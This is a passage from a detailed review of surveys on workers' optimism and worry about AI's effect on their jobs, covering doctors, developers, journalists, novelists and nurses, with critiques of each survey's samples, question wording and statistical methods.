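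Doctors can expect AI to reduce the need for doctors and still feel positive about it. In the Turkish survey, 86% were positive about AI in medicine, so at least 54% of respondents must have been positive and expected medicine to need fewer physicians. Özçıbık Işık and colleagues interpreted the expected fall in demand as a sign that AI could make healthcare more efficient. Some of Pew's AI specialists held a similar pair of views.

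Torricelli and colleagues also asked how AI made respondents feel about their own future careers, which is closer to optimism about work than most of these questions. Optimism was the most common answer (34%), followed by worry (30%) and enthusiasm (13%), while 9% chose anxiety. Since respondents could pick only one feeling, the survey can't show how many felt both hopeful and worried. Women were more likely than men to choose worry or anxiety (48% against 30%). Radiologists' feelings did not differ significantly from those of other doctors, even though 93% of respondents named radiology among the specialties that AI would affect most.

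The team didn't check whether doctors who rated themselves more competent with AI were also more hopeful. Their statistical model included age, sex, region and specialty, and explained very little of the variation in feelings.

### Ten tests in 115 studies

*Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In* (Hwang, Hejazian and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 115 surveys of doctors and medical trainees published between 2018 and 2024. In 60 of them, the researchers concluded that respondents were "cautiously optimistic". The phrase describes attitudes to AI in healthcare as a whole, so it doesn't show that doctors expect AI to be good for their jobs. In 15 studies, radiologists and pathologists were not significantly more worried about being replaced than doctors in specialties with fewer uses for AI.

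All 115 studies used convenience samples, usually drawn from the mailing list of a society or hospital. In 99 of them, the researchers warned that people with strong views or more knowledge might have been more willing to reply.

Of the 76 studies that assessed knowledge of AI, 66 relied on self-ratings and ten used a test. Hwang and colleagues nevertheless combined both kinds of study to estimate that about 20% of doctors and trainees have high knowledge of AI and 36% have low knowledge. The results varied so much that these averages mean little. Hwang and colleagues calculated that around 98% of the variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance, and grouping the studies by country, specialty or career stage did not reduce it much.

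The reviewers also report that doctors with a good conceptual grasp of AI were more receptive to it. They base this on 21 studies that compared knowledge with attitudes, but they don't estimate the size of the link. Most of the literature relies on doctors rating their own knowledge, so the finding is best read as describing doctors who think they understand AI.

Their search ended in December 2024, and doctors' experience with AI has changed quickly since. According to AuntMinnie's *Physicians mixed on patient use of AI to interpret radiology results*, the share of American physicians who use AI in their practice rose from 38% in 2023 to more than 81% in 2026. Doctors who called their knowledge "basic" before they had used a chatbot might rate it differently now, though using AI every day wouldn't necessarily teach them how it works.

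### The "optimism–knowledge gap"

Several recent papers describe doctors as enthusiastic about AI but ignorant of it. Perrella, di Micco and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the “Optimism–Knowledge Gap”*, surveyed 362 Italian clinicians through LinkedIn and WhatsApp. As evidence of optimism, they cite the 90% who were moderately or very interested in learning more about AI, but a doctor who dreads AI could be just as interested. Their evidence of ignorance is also self-reported, since it rests on the 33% of general practitioners who said they understood some of AI's benefits but not its limitations.

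The choice of sample probably widened this gap. Perrella and colleagues excluded radiologists and other specialists who might already have worked with AI, to avoid bias from their experience. They also report that general practitioners were significantly more likely than hospital clinicians never to have used an AI tool (44% against 35%, *p* = .045). However, their test statistic corresponds to a *p*-value of about .08, which is above the usual threshold for significance.

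Wiedermann, Piccoliori and colleagues (2026) took up the phrase in *Conditional Acceptance and the Optimism–Knowledge Gap*, a review of 35 studies from Italy. They applied it to groups in which most respondents were positive about AI or interested in it, most rated their own knowledge as inadequate, and few had training or practical experience. A group could meet that definition without any test of its members' knowledge. The reviewers found no study of health professionals with a representative sample. They also misreported one result. Of Torricelli's doctors, 98% expected AI to bring some benefit to healthcare, and 74% of those who listed the main benefits included fewer errors, but the review gives 98% as the share who believed AI would reduce medical errors.

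Abedin, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare professionals show high AI enthusiasm but limited knowledge*, surveyed 148 people, most of whom worked in Germany. Of these, 76% were excited about the changes AI would bring to medicine, and 20% felt well informed about AI in healthcare. The team reports this as a gap of 56 percentage points, but the two statements don't share a scale. A doctor may know a fair amount about AI and still hesitate to call herself well informed about such a fast-changing field.

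The weak correlation between the two answers, which the team also treats as evidence of the gap, would be just as weak in a hospital where everyone was an expert and nearly everyone was excited. It does show that people who felt better informed were only slightly more excited. Excitement correlated at .17 with feeling informed about AI in general and at .10 with feeling informed about AI in healthcare. Of 100 people in the upper half for feeling informed, you would expect about 56 to be in the upper half for excitement in the first case and about 53 in the second. Staff at institutions that already used AI felt better informed than those at institutions where nobody discussed it, but they weren't significantly more excited.

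This is hard to reconcile with the large odds ratios from 2019, even though both studies used self-ratings. One likely reason is that Abedin and colleagues asked about excitement, whereas Huisman's team counted plans to learn about AI and build it. People who intend to study a subject often know something about it already.

### Is it ignorance or modesty?

Doctors' ratings of their own knowledge depend heavily on the wording of the answer choices. In the survey by Cofini and colleagues, 65% chose "basic" and 2% chose "advanced". Torricelli and colleagues found that 47% called their competence "mild". The team later treats "mild" as meaning "fair", which makes most of the sample seem reasonably competent. In *Perceptions of artificial intelligence for radiographic image accuracy*, 91% of 81 radiology students, interns and technologists in Saudi Arabia rated their knowledge of AI as good to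 excellent, though they are unlikely to have known that much more than Italian doctors.

Interviews in Poland suggest that self-ratings of AI knowledge can be too high as well as too low. *The anatomy of AI implementation skepticism in Polish healthcare* reports no significant link between health professionals' self-rated knowledge of AI and the barriers they saw to using it. Six of the 13 interview sources contained signs that people who claimed high knowledge understood AI only at the level of popular science. Interviewees also said that real familiarity could make someone more critical, because it makes them aware of error rates and legal liability. If both accounts are right, confident beginners and wary experts would give the same self-rating but have quite different expectations of AI.

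A questionnaire scored like a test can also measure things other than knowledge. *Knowledge, attitudes, and practices toward artificial intelligence among health sciences students* reports an average "accuracy" of 43% for Palestinian students on seven items, but one item asked whether the student had attended an AI course or workshop, and "yes" counted as correct. *Solicitude toward artificial intelligence among health care providers*, a Saudi study, came closer to a proper test, with 20 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as AI's components and applications.

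Cofini and colleagues gave doctors a problem that tested their knowledge of medicine rather than of AI. They described a patient with a fever, swollen lymph nodes and a genital ulcer, and asked for views on three diagnoses that ChatGPT had suggested. The correct diagnosis was the one 89% agreed with. Wiedermann and colleagues take this to show that doctors can recognise good AI output without having used AI tools. But a doctor who had never heard of ChatGPT could have done as well if she knew the diseases.

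### Students and other health workers

Medical students don't seem to share one outlook on AI. In *Self-reported artificial intelligence use, knowledge, and perceptions among undergraduate medical students*, 14% of 278 students at a Peruvian university agreed that AI would replace physicians, and 82% expected it to bring major advances in medicine. Nearly nine in ten said they had basic knowledge of AI, and their most common source was social media. In *Factors associated with choosing diagnostic radiology as a future specialty*, 32% of Palestinian medical students agreed that AI would replace radiologists within their lifetime, and 40% thought it would reduce the number needed. Students may find it easier to imagine AI replacing doctors in someone else's specialty than replacing doctors in general.

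Radiographers, the staff who operate scanners, were more hopeful than the radiologists who interpret the images. *The evolution of radiographers*, a European survey, found that 36% expected AI to increase job opportunities and 29% expected it to reduce them. Just over half thought it would strengthen their professional role. Among members of the European Society of Radiology in 2024, pessimists outnumbered optimists by 28% to 20%. Radiographers may be less worried because positioning a frightened patient in a scanner is harder to hand over to software than interpreting an image.

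## Surveys of other professions, from programmers to novelists

Few doctors expect AI to end their profession, but opinions vary more across other professions. Most software developers favour using AI tools at work, while half of British novelists think AI is likely to replace their work entirely. One possible reason is that AI produces what novelists sell, whereas it helps developers produce what they sell. Developers are also more likely to have a salary, and they use AI much more.

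But the surveys asked about different things, and that accounts for some of the gap.

### Four surveys and their questions

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers answer one another's questions. Its *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) had 30,903 responses from 169 countries. Of the 14,428 people who answered a question about using AI tools in their work, 62% were favourable and 22% unfavourable.

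That question measures how receptive developers are to AI, not what they expect to happen to their jobs. In the same survey, 33% of developers were unhappy at work and only 22% were happy. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) comes closer to measuring optimism about work. It reports that 64% of developers did not see AI as a threat to their job, down from 68% in 2024. The other 36% either saw a threat or weren't sure.

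Anyone can take Stack Overflow's survey, which the company promotes mainly through its own website, blog and email list, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026). The survey may miss some of the keenest AI users, because people who now take their questions to a chatbot have less reason to visit the site. Surveys advertised as being about AI, by contrast, probably attract developers who already use AI and care about it, according to a warning in beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey*.

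The survey of journalists has the best sample of the four. For the Reuters Institute's *AI adoption by UK journalists and their newsrooms*, researchers picked 18,263 journalists at random from a media database and emailed them up to ten times each between August and November 2024. They got 1,004 usable responses, a response rate of at least 5.5%. The share of men in the sample is about seven percentage points higher than in census figures for the profession. Men were slightly more likely than women to see AI as a large opportunity (17% against 12%), but correcting for this would change the overall result by less than half a percentage point. Researchers can't make the same correction for journalists who ignored the emails because the subject bored or annoyed them.

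The researchers asked separately how much of a threat AI was to journalism and how much of an opportunity. Of the respondents, 62% saw a large or very large threat, and 15% saw a large or very large opportunity. Five percent saw both, and 29% saw neither.

Clementine Collett of the University of Cambridge surveyed 258 published novelists in Britain between February and May 2025. According to the university's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*, 51% thought AI was likely to end up replacing their work entirely, and 85% expected it to lower their future income. At least 34% therefore expected to earn less but did not think AI was likely to replace their work entirely. In her own summary, Collett writes "displace" instead of "replace". "Displace" could also describe a novelist whose books are as good as ever but no longer sell.

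The novelists were not hostile to AI in general. Of the 332 people in Collett's survey, who also included literary agents and publishing staff, 80% agreed that AI benefits parts of society.

The fourth survey, *2026 State of the Game Industry* (2026), comes from GDC, which runs a large conference for people who make video games. It covers more than 2,300 people. They included marketers, executives and investors as well as developers, and just over half were in the United States, according to Craig's *Over 50% of game developers say generative AI is harming the industry*. Tech4Gamers' *More Than 50% Of Developers Now Consider Generative AI Negative* reports that 52% of respondents said generative AI was having a negative impact on the industry, while 7% were positive. The article also describes the 52% as opposing any use of generative AI in making games, which is a much stronger position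 than thinking it harms the industry.

| Who answered | What they judged | Hopeful | Worried | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers, 2026 | Using AI tools in their work | 62% | 22% | Stack Overflow |
| Software developers, 2025 | Whether AI threatens their job | 64% saw no threat | 36% saw a threat or weren't sure | Stack Overflow |
| British journalists, 2024 | AI as a threat to journalism and as an opportunity for it | 15% | 62% | Reuters Institute |
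| Game industry workers, 2026 | AI's impact on their industry | 7% | 52% | GDC |
| British novelists, 2025 | Whether AI is likely to replace their work entirely | No figure | 51% | University of Cambridge |
| British novelists, 2025 | AI's effect on their future income | No figure | 85% | University of Cambridge |

The first row shouldn't be ranked with the others because it is about tools, not jobs or a profession's future. The second row is about seeing no threat from AI, which is a weaker answer than expecting it to do some good.

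Journalists and game workers are the easiest to compare, since both groups judged a whole industry. Game workers chose one answer, so the fairest match is with journalists who saw only a large threat (56%) or only a large opportunity (9%). Those shares are close to GDC's 52% and 7%. However, a journalist who feels secure in their job could still call AI a large threat to journalism, for example because it fills the internet with false stories. When asked about possible harms, 60% of journalists were extremely concerned about public trust in journalism and 57% about accuracy.

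Developers and novelists probably differ more in how they see their own work than the gap between 36% and 51% suggests, because novelists were asked about complete replacement, which is more extreme than the threat developers were asked about. A developer who expects AI to take over half of her tasks could reasonably call it a threat, but a novelist with the same expectation should say that complete replacement is unlikely.

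### Changes over time

Stack Overflow's *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026) reports that the share of surveyed developers who were favourable to using AI tools fell from 72% in 2024 to 60% in 2025, while the unfavourable share rose from 6% to 20%. The company's explanation, which is mainly about people learning to code, is that the novelty wore off as they got wrong or confusing answers.

A change in who answered could explain most of the fall. In 2024, the question about liking AI tools appears to have gone only to people who used them or intended to. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), it clearly went to non-users too, because nearly everyone who answered the question about using AI also answered the one about liking it. That year, 16% of respondents neither used AI tools nor planned to. If none of them was favourable, then 71% of everyone else was, almost the same as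 the year before.

The 2025 and 2026 results are easier to compare. Both the favourable and the unfavourable share rose by a point or two, but the strength of feeling changed more. "Very favourable" rose from 23% to 32%, and "very unfavourable" fell from 10% to 7%. Stack Overflow had also renamed the milder answers, so that "favourable" became "somewhat favourable". This may have pushed some contented developers up to "very favourable", but it should also have pushed unhappy ones towards "very unfavourable", and that share fell. The 2026 respondents therefore seem to have been a little warmer towards AI.

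The respondents may also have been different people from the year before. The share who worked in a one-person business rose from 4% to 10.5% in a year, and Stack Overflow suggests that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, are helping developers to work on their own. But Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) says that about the same percentage as before were freelance, contracting or self-employed, which makes a sudden rise in self-employment less likely. The extra solo workers can't explain much of the change in opinion anyway, because about 95% of them would have to be favourable to lift the overall figure from 60% to 62% on their own.

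The apparent change in trust is much larger and much less believable. Stack Overflow reports that the share of developers with some trust in AI's output rose from 31% to more than 87% in a year, but the answer options had changed. In 2025 developers could say that they trusted or distrusted the output's accuracy, and 46% said they distrusted it. In 2026 they chose among descriptions of when they trusted it, and 48% chose "when I can easily verify the output", the most popular answer. Many developers who distrusted AI in 2025 could have picked that answer without changing their minds.

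Game workers' opinions of AI have worsened sharply, at least on the published figures. TechSpot and Craig report that the share who saw a negative impact rose from 18% to 30% and then to 52% over two years. GDC warns that comparisons between years are difficult because it changed the 2026 survey, revising the questions, widening its reach and customising it for different groups.

New respondents alone probably didn't cause the rise from 30% to 52%. If opinion among the kind of people who answered in 2025 had stayed the same, newcomers would have had to make up almost a third of the 2026 sample, even if all of them had given the negative answer. And if GDC's wider reach brought in more people from the business side, it may have made the result less negative, since they use AI more than people in studios do. Different wording is harder to rule out as a cause. Game workers have probably become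 more negative, but these figures don't show by how much.

### Does AI make the product or help the worker?

Novelists' answers fit the idea that people object to AI most when it makes what they sell. In Collett's survey, 97% were "extremely negative" about AI writing whole novels and 87% about it writing short sections. The share was 43% for editing and 30% for looking up facts. The same people answered all four questions, so differences between samples can't explain the pattern. A third of the novelists used AI, mostly for tasks they considered non-creative.

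Novelists also had commercial reasons to worry. Some said they now had to compete with many AI-generated books, and others had found books on Amazon under their own names that they hadn't written. Two-thirds of Collett's respondents thought romance authors were "extremely threatened", a slightly larger share than said the same of thriller or crime writers. This shows which genres people in publishing consider easiest to imitate, but not whether romance authors are more worried than other novelists.

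Developers are hard to reconcile with the idea that people turn against AI whenever it makes their product. Writing code is one of the things AI does best, and 67% of developers who use AI at work have it generate code in areas they already know, so on that view they should be among its fiercest critics.

One reply is that employers pay for software that works, and code is only part of that, while a novelist's readers pay for the text itself. Someone still has to decide what software to build, check it and keep it running. Only 20% of developers used AI to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems. Checking also took real work in 2025, when 66% of developers complained of AI solutions that were "almost right, but not quite".

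This reply is weak because you can redefine almost any profession's product to match how its members feel about AI. Newspapers might say that they sell verified reporting and that the text is only part of it, which should make journalists as relaxed as developers. Yet most journalists consider AI a large threat, even though they also use it mostly as an assistant. About half of them use it at least monthly to transcribe or caption recordings and a third to translate, while only 10% use it to write first drafts.

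Differences within journalism slightly support the idea. Broadcast journalists were more likely than newspaper journalists to see AI as a large opportunity (22% against 11%), and AI produces passable text more easily than passable television news. Magazine journalists, who also mostly sell text, fell in between, at 16%. The Reuters Institute considers these differences small.

### Salaries and fees

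How people are paid could matter because it determines who gains when AI saves time. A salaried developer who finishes a task in half the time earns the same that month. A copywriter who charges by the word may be offered half as much or lose the client.

Like copywriters, many novelists can lose work to AI even if it never writes a good novel. Collett says that most authors can't live on novels alone and rely on other work, such as copywriting and translation, which generative AI is reducing. The median author in Britain earned £7,000 in 2022. Some of the 39% of novelists who said that AI had already reduced their income were describing the loss of this other work, so their pessimism is partly about the jobs that support their novel-writing.

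A salary isn't enough to make journalists calm about AI. Of those surveyed, 62% called AI a large threat, but only 37% were freelance or self-employed. Even if every one of those had called it a large threat, at least 39% of the others must have done so too. After allowing for age and sex, the researchers found no link between journalists' type of contract and how often they used AI, but that doesn't show whether freelancers were more worried. The fairest test of this explanation would be to ask salaried and freelance members of one profession the same question.

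Authority seems to matter more than the type of contract. Among journalists with the power to make long-term decisions about their organisation, 34% saw AI as a large opportunity, which implies about 11% among everyone else. Even in this senior group, though, 53% saw a large threat. Senior journalists often decide how a newsroom will use AI, and they are less likely to be replaced by it. The same reasoning would explain why British employers were so much more positive than the British public in the King's College London research.

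### People who already use AI

In two of these professions, people who use AI often were more positive about it. Among developers in 2026, 71% of daily users viewed AI favourably, compared with 62% of all respondents. The 62% includes the daily users, so the gap between them and other developers is larger than these figures show. Among journalists, 45% of daily users saw AI as a large opportunity, three times the overall share, but 48% of daily users saw it as a large threat.

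Developers at different stages of their careers show a fainter version of the same pattern.

| Developers in 2025 | Use AI tools daily | Favourable to using them | Trust their accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to code | 40% | 53% | 37% |
| 1 to 5 years' work | 56% | 63% | 34% |
| 5 to 10 years' work | 53% | 63% | 33% |
| More than 10 years' work | 47% | 60% | 31% |

Liking AI isn't the same as trusting its accuracy. Learners used AI least and liked it least, yet trusted its accuracy slightly more than anyone else. Experienced developers trusted it least but were more favourable than learners. They can spot and fix mistakes in the code, so a tool that makes them is still useful to them. A learner may not notice the mistakes, and may also wonder whether the job she is training for will exist when she finishes.

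The Reuters Institute takes its result to show how important use is in shaping attitudes, but the influence could just as easily run the other way, because journalists who expect AI to be useful have more reason to try it. The way the survey measured use makes this more likely. When shown a list of 31 tasks, 27% of journalists reported using AI daily for at least one of them, but when asked simply how often they worked with AI, only 11% said daily. The attitude results use the second measure. Someone who runs a grammar checker every day without thinking of it as AI would not count as a daily user. The 11% recognise themselves as users of AI, and they may well be its enthusiasts. They are also only about 110 people, so their figures could easily be nine points out in either direction.

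Some people use AI because their employers require it, so the number of users can grow without anyone liking AI more. Wccftech quotes a game developer in Ukraine who calls AI theft and expects to lose their job for refusing to use it. Among developers, the share using AI tools rose from 62% in 2024 to 79% in 2025. Favourable opinion fell that year, and even if the fall came entirely from the change in who answered, there is no sign that the extra use made developers more favourable.

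Use also explains only part of the difference between professions. Game workers and novelists are gloomier than developers and far less likely to use AI in their work. About a third of each group does. Within the game industry, 30% of people in studios use it, compared with 58% in publishing, support and marketing. But 84% of journalists have used AI for at least one journalistic task, and they are gloomy too. Even if daily use gave every journalist the views of today's daily users, nearly half would still see AI as a large threat to journalism.

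### What journalists know about AI

According to Wccftech, GDC's report says that people in the game industry seem to like generative AI less as they learn more about it. The evidence quoted is that opinion worsened as use grew, but yearly totals can't show whether the people who dislike AI are the ones who know most about it. Game workers have also lived through layoffs, which could turn them against a technology that managers hope will save labour.

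The Reuters Institute's survey allows a better check, because it tested journalists' knowledge with six true-or-false statements about AI, such as the true statement that deep learning is a type of machine learning. Of those who got at least five right, 24% saw AI as a large opportunity, compared with 15% of all journalists. They were about as likely as less knowledgeable journalists to see it as a large threat, though the deficit model would lead you to expect them to be less worried.

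Five of the six statements on the test were true, so a journalist who marked everything "true" would score five and join the most knowledgeable group. People who tend to agree with whatever they read may also be more likely to agree that AI is an opportunity, which could produce some of the nine-point difference. But they should also be more likely to agree that AI is a threat, and the high scorers showed no clear sign of that.

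Journalists who scored well on the test of AI knowledge tended to be more concerned than other journalists about AI's ethical risks, such as lost trust and unoriginal stories. Those who used AI every day were considerably less concerned.

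## How expectations divide into optimism and pessimism

Workers who use AI often are almost evenly split on what it means for the job market. In a May 2026 survey with CNBC, SurveyMonkey (2026) found that 36% of workers who used AI daily or weekly said AI made them more optimistic about the job market, while 35% said it made them more pessimistic.

In SurveyMonkey's August results, which separate daily AI users from weekly ones, only the daily users were evenly split between optimism and pessimism.

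| Use of AI at work | More optimistic | More pessimistic | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 35% | 33% | 32% |
| Weekly | 16% | 35% | 49% |
| Once a month or less | 7% | 52% | 41% |
| Never | 5% | 31% | 64% |

Daily users were about as likely to be pessimistic as people who never use AI, but they were far more likely to be optimistic and far less likely to take neither side. Occasional users were the most pessimistic group. They were also more likely than regular users to have ethical concerns about AI (37% against 26%), so some may use it rarely because they dislike it. The survey covered 1,686 workers and students in total, according to CIO Dive, so the figures for each group are rough.

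The middle group is large in other surveys too. Fortune (2026) reports that 30% of employed Americans said AI had made them more confident in their career prospects and nearly a quarter said less confident, leaving almost half who said neither.

None of these questions can identify ambivalent people, because respondents had to pick one direction or none. The Reuters Institute's survey of British journalists can, because it had separate questions about opportunity and threat. If the two views were unrelated, about 9% of journalists would have seen both a large opportunity and a large threat. Only 5% did, so journalists who saw a large opportunity were less likely than others to see a large threat, though a third of them still did.

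Some people who seem ambivalent about AI have one opinion about using it and another about what it will do to their jobs. Fortune interviewed Scott Segal, a social worker who regularly uses AI to find health care resources for elderly patients and believes it could soon replace him.

### Sorting people by their pattern of answers

Counting who gave both answers works well with two questions. With more questions, researchers often use latent profile analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of people with similar patterns of scores. In *Artificial Intelligence Perceptions and Readiness Among Clinical Nurses*, Yang, Hu and Zeng (2026) applied it to 1,018 nurses in Chinese public hospitals. The nurses filled in questionnaires on their attitudes to AI, self-rated understanding of it (which the researchers call "AI literacy"), confidence in using it and anxiety about it. Only one of the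 four parts of the anxiety questionnaire was about being replaced at work.

The method assumes that the nurses belong to a few hidden groups, each with its own typical scores. It works like this:

1. The researchers convert each score into a distance from the average, so that a long questionnaire doesn't count for more than a short one.
2. They choose a number of groups, such as three, and the software starts with a guess at each group's size and average scores.
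3. The software calculates how likely each nurse is to belong to each group. Suppose there are two groups, with 70% and 30% of the nurses, and one nurse's scores are four times as common in the smaller group. The odds that she belongs to it are 0.3 × 4 to 0.7, a probability of about 63%.
4. It uses these probabilities to recalculate the groups' sizes and averages, then repeats steps 3 and 4 until the numbers settle.
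5. The researchers run the analysis again with other numbers of groups, compare the results and give the groups names.

Yang and colleagues divided the nurses into three groups. The largest, 67% of the nurses, had the least favourable attitudes, the lowest self-rated understanding and confidence, and moderate anxiety. Another 12% had the most favourable attitudes, the highest self-rated understanding and the least anxiety. They called the other 21% "ambivalent" because these nurses had middling attitudes and self-rated understanding but the highest confidence and the highest anxiety.

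Nurses outside the largest group were more likely to have had AI training and to work in top-tier hospitals. But training was associated with ambivalence at least as much as with calm. Of the nurses with professional AI training, 31% were in the ambivalent group and 17% in the calm, favourable one, compared with 16% and 11% of those with no training.

The ambivalent nurses may be people who tend to agree with whatever they read. The attitude questionnaire mixes favourable and unfavourable statements, so a nurse who agreed with all of them would get a middling score. Agreeing with everything would also lower her score for self-rated understanding, because three of that questionnaire's 12 statements count in reverse. Yang and colleagues mention no reversed statements in the confidence and anxiety questionnaires, so she would score very high on both. The ambivalent group's scores follow this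 same pattern. The researchers excluded anyone who finished in under three minutes, but a nurse could spend two and a half seconds on each of the 75 statements and still be included.

The number of groups is also partly a matter of judgement. The main measures of fit kept improving up to six groups, the most Yang and colleagues tried. They chose three partly because each further group improved the fit less, and partly because some of the extra groups were very small.

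Latent profile analysis can produce groups even when people differ only in degree. *Latent Profiles of Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence Applications* divided nurses in traditional Chinese medicine into groups with low (25%), moderate (40%) and high (35%) acceptance of AI. The groups had similar patterns of answers across all 15 questions and differed mainly in level, so they are better described as three ranges on a single scale than as distinct types of nurse.

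Even the size of the groups can be unstable. In *Receptiveness of physicians towards artificial intelligence-driven drug prescription*, a related method split 2,708 Chinese doctors almost exactly in half, into "optimists" and "pragmatists". When the researchers repeated the analysis on 1,000 random resamples of their data, the share of optimists averaged 65%, with a standard deviation of 16 points, so the even split is not a reliable estimate. The "optimists" were doctors with favourable views of AI that prescribes drugs, which is closer to receptivity than to optimism about work.

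People can also divide differently when asked about AI in general and about jobs. *Heterogeneity in AI attitudes, anxiety, and acceptance among psychology students*, which also covers trainee psychotherapists, put 12% of respondents in a negative group for general attitudes to AI, but 37% in a highly anxious group for jobs. At least a quarter of all respondents were therefore highly anxious about jobs without being hostile to AI in general. Only 9% were in an ambivalent group for general attitudes.

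People's wider values don't seem to explain whether they are for or against AI either. *Conditional Values* (2026) grouped people from 24 samples of the international World Values Survey by their views on subjects other than AI. The groups explained only 0.7% of the variation in whether people viewed AI favourably. Even in a group strongly closed to other races, religions and languages, 51% of those with an opinion on AI were favourable.

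### What people write to a chatbot

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines what people chose to write to a chatbot rather than how they answered survey questions. The Stanford University team studied 249,834 conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from April 25 to May 9, 2026. To protect users' privacy, Anthropic ran the analysis with its own software and gave the researchers only grouped results.

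An AI model picked out 17,004 conversations, or 6.8% of the total, that seemed to involve the impact of AI or other technology on jobs, careers or the future of work. The model then rated how optimistic each user was about AI's effect on work.

| Score | Meaning | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Highly pessimistic | 0.4% |
| 2 | Moderately pessimistic | 1.8% |
| 3 | Neutral, mixed or uncertain | 34.6% |
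| 4 | Moderately optimistic | 45.0% |
| 5 | Highly optimistic | 18.3% |

Optimistic conversations outnumbered pessimistic ones by almost 29 to one, whereas the daily users in SurveyMonkey's August survey were evenly split. The most obvious explanation is that people who think AI will ruin their careers have less reason to use Claude. Those who do use it mostly want help with something. A bookkeeper who asks for a retraining plan, for example, may be frightened for her job but still write in a brisk, practical tone. The figures also count conversations rather than people, so a heavy user can appear many times.

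The scoring instructions probably raised the results as well. They allowed a 4 for someone who thought AI would "improve productivity, though some concerns remain". A worker who says AI makes her faster but will lead to layoffs could get a 4 for the first opinion or a 2 for the second. A score of 3 covered people who saw both opportunities and threats as well as people who were uncertain, so the study can't show how many users were ambivalent.

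Shao and colleagues could do little to check the scores. For each measure, they compared the model's ratings with their own on ten random conversations from a public collection. The ratings matched 56% of the time at first, and they rewrote the instructions until the ratings matched every time. The final instructions worked on those conversations but may not work on others. If people in the public collection discussed AI and work as rarely as Claude users did, there was about an even chance that none of the ten conversations mentioned the subject.

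The model also tended to default to 3 when it rated how people worded and organised their requests, so the researchers extended those scales from five points to six. They left the optimism scale at five, which may have enlarged its middle group. They don't report how optimism varied with users' countries or tasks, so the study can't show which users were hopeful or whether they knew more about AI.

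### Interviews with professionals

In an interview, people can explain what they are hopeful or worried about. Anthropic (2025) had Claude interview 1,250 professionals for 10 to 15 minutes each. They were 1,000 people from a range of occupations, 125 scientists and 125 creative workers, all recruited through websites that pay people for small tasks.

Anthropic sells the technology these people were discussing, and its own model conducted the interviews and helped analyse them. The company acknowledges that people may answer an AI interviewer differently from a human one, and that its sample may lean towards positive views. It published the transcripts, so other researchers can check its analysis.

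Anthropic begins its summary of the results by saying that people are optimistic about the role AI plays in their work. Among the 1,000 general professionals, 65% were satisfied with that role, but 55% expressed anxiety about AI's impact on their future. At least 20% must have been both satisfied with AI's current role and anxious about its future impact. Forty-one percent felt secure in their work and believed that human skills can't be replaced.

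In 2025, scientists were generally not afraid of losing their jobs, partly because they didn't think AI could do the core of their research. They may have become more worried as AI improved.

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* covers a much larger set of interviews, with 80,508 Claude users in December 2025. The company concludes that hope and alarm coexist in each person rather than dividing people into camps. Its figures support this less for jobs and money than for other subjects. While 28% of users discussed economic gains from AI, 18% discussed economic displacement, such as losing work to it. The correlation between discussing one and discussing the other was .16, the lowest of five such pairs, which averaged .25.

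A correlation of .16 implies that about 8% of people discussed both hope and fear about money, compared with 5% if the two were unrelated. Only about a fifth of those who discussed either one discussed both. The slight link between them may come partly from talkative people, who have more to say about everything.

Fear of displacement varied little across occupations, while experience of economic gain varied much more. Among independent workers, such as entrepreneurs and small business owners, 47% said AI had already brought them real economic gains, compared with 14% of institutional employees. In SurveyMonkey's survey, daily AI users and non-users also differed much more in hope than in fear.

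How many people report a fear depends heavily on how researchers ask about it. When an interviewer asked North American Claude users an open question about their concerns, about 25% raised jobs or the economy. In a separate survey, Anthropic showed Americans a list of 20 possible harms, and 64% said they were worried about job loss. Some of the gap may be because the people in that survey weren't all Claude users, but a list also reminds people of worries they might not have mentioned.

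### What the labels hide

Whether someone counts as an optimist can depend on how far ahead the question looks. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski et al., 2026) found that American workers put their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20% on average. A worker who gives that answer expects to keep her job for the next two years. But if she thinks the risk will stay the same in every two-year period, she should put her chance of losing it within ten years at 67%, which sounds pessimistic.

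The labels also don't show whose work people have in mind. In a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia (2026), employed people mostly denied that AI was directly affecting their own jobs or career opportunities, but agreed that it was affecting the overall job market. In SurveyMonkey's May survey, 53% of workers said AI was taking away opportunities for entry-level workers, but only 29% said the same of senior workers. Some people expect to benefit while others lose. One creative director told Anthropic's interviewer that "my gain is another creative's loss", because AI had replaced a photographer who used to charge $2,000 a day.

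People can also keep a job and lose the part of it they value. *Perception of AI-induced occupational replacement risk and withdrawal behavior* draws on the idea of an identity threat, which includes losing the activities through which people express who they are. A communications professional in Anthropic's interviews expected AI to take over most of the job, leaving them to instruct the software and check its work. A pastor hoped that AI would take over administrative work and leave more time to be with people. These expectations are nearly opposite, but both people would be counted as safe if the question were about job loss.

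Researchers in training draw similar distinctions between tasks. *Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work* (2026) sorted PhD students into four groups by how comfortable they were with AI in different parts of research. The largest group was fairly comfortable using it to follow and summarise the literature, but much less comfortable using it to write, analyse data or design experiments. Even the 16% who were comfortable with AI in every part of research preferred using it for the literature. The study measured how receptive students were to AI, not what they expect to happen to their careers. But a survey that recorded them only as hopeful or worried about AI at work would miss these differences between tasks.

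## Tests of knowledge set beside self-ratings

People who say they understand AI well do barely better on tests of it than people who say they don't. In *Beyond AI Literacy*, Verí (2026) pooled three studies in which people rated their own AI literacy and also took a test of it. The correlations between rating and score were .21, .04 and .05. The pooled correlation was .055, with a 95% interval from −.047 to .156.

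Of 100 people in the upper half on the test, about 52 would also be in the upper half for self-rated understanding, with an interval of about 48 to 55.

Much of the research that reports people's knowledge of AI, including most of the work on doctors, therefore measures something closer to confidence. Verí cites a 2024 review by Tomáš Lintner that found 16 scales for measuring AI literacy, of which 13 were self-ratings and three were tests.

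### How the three results combine

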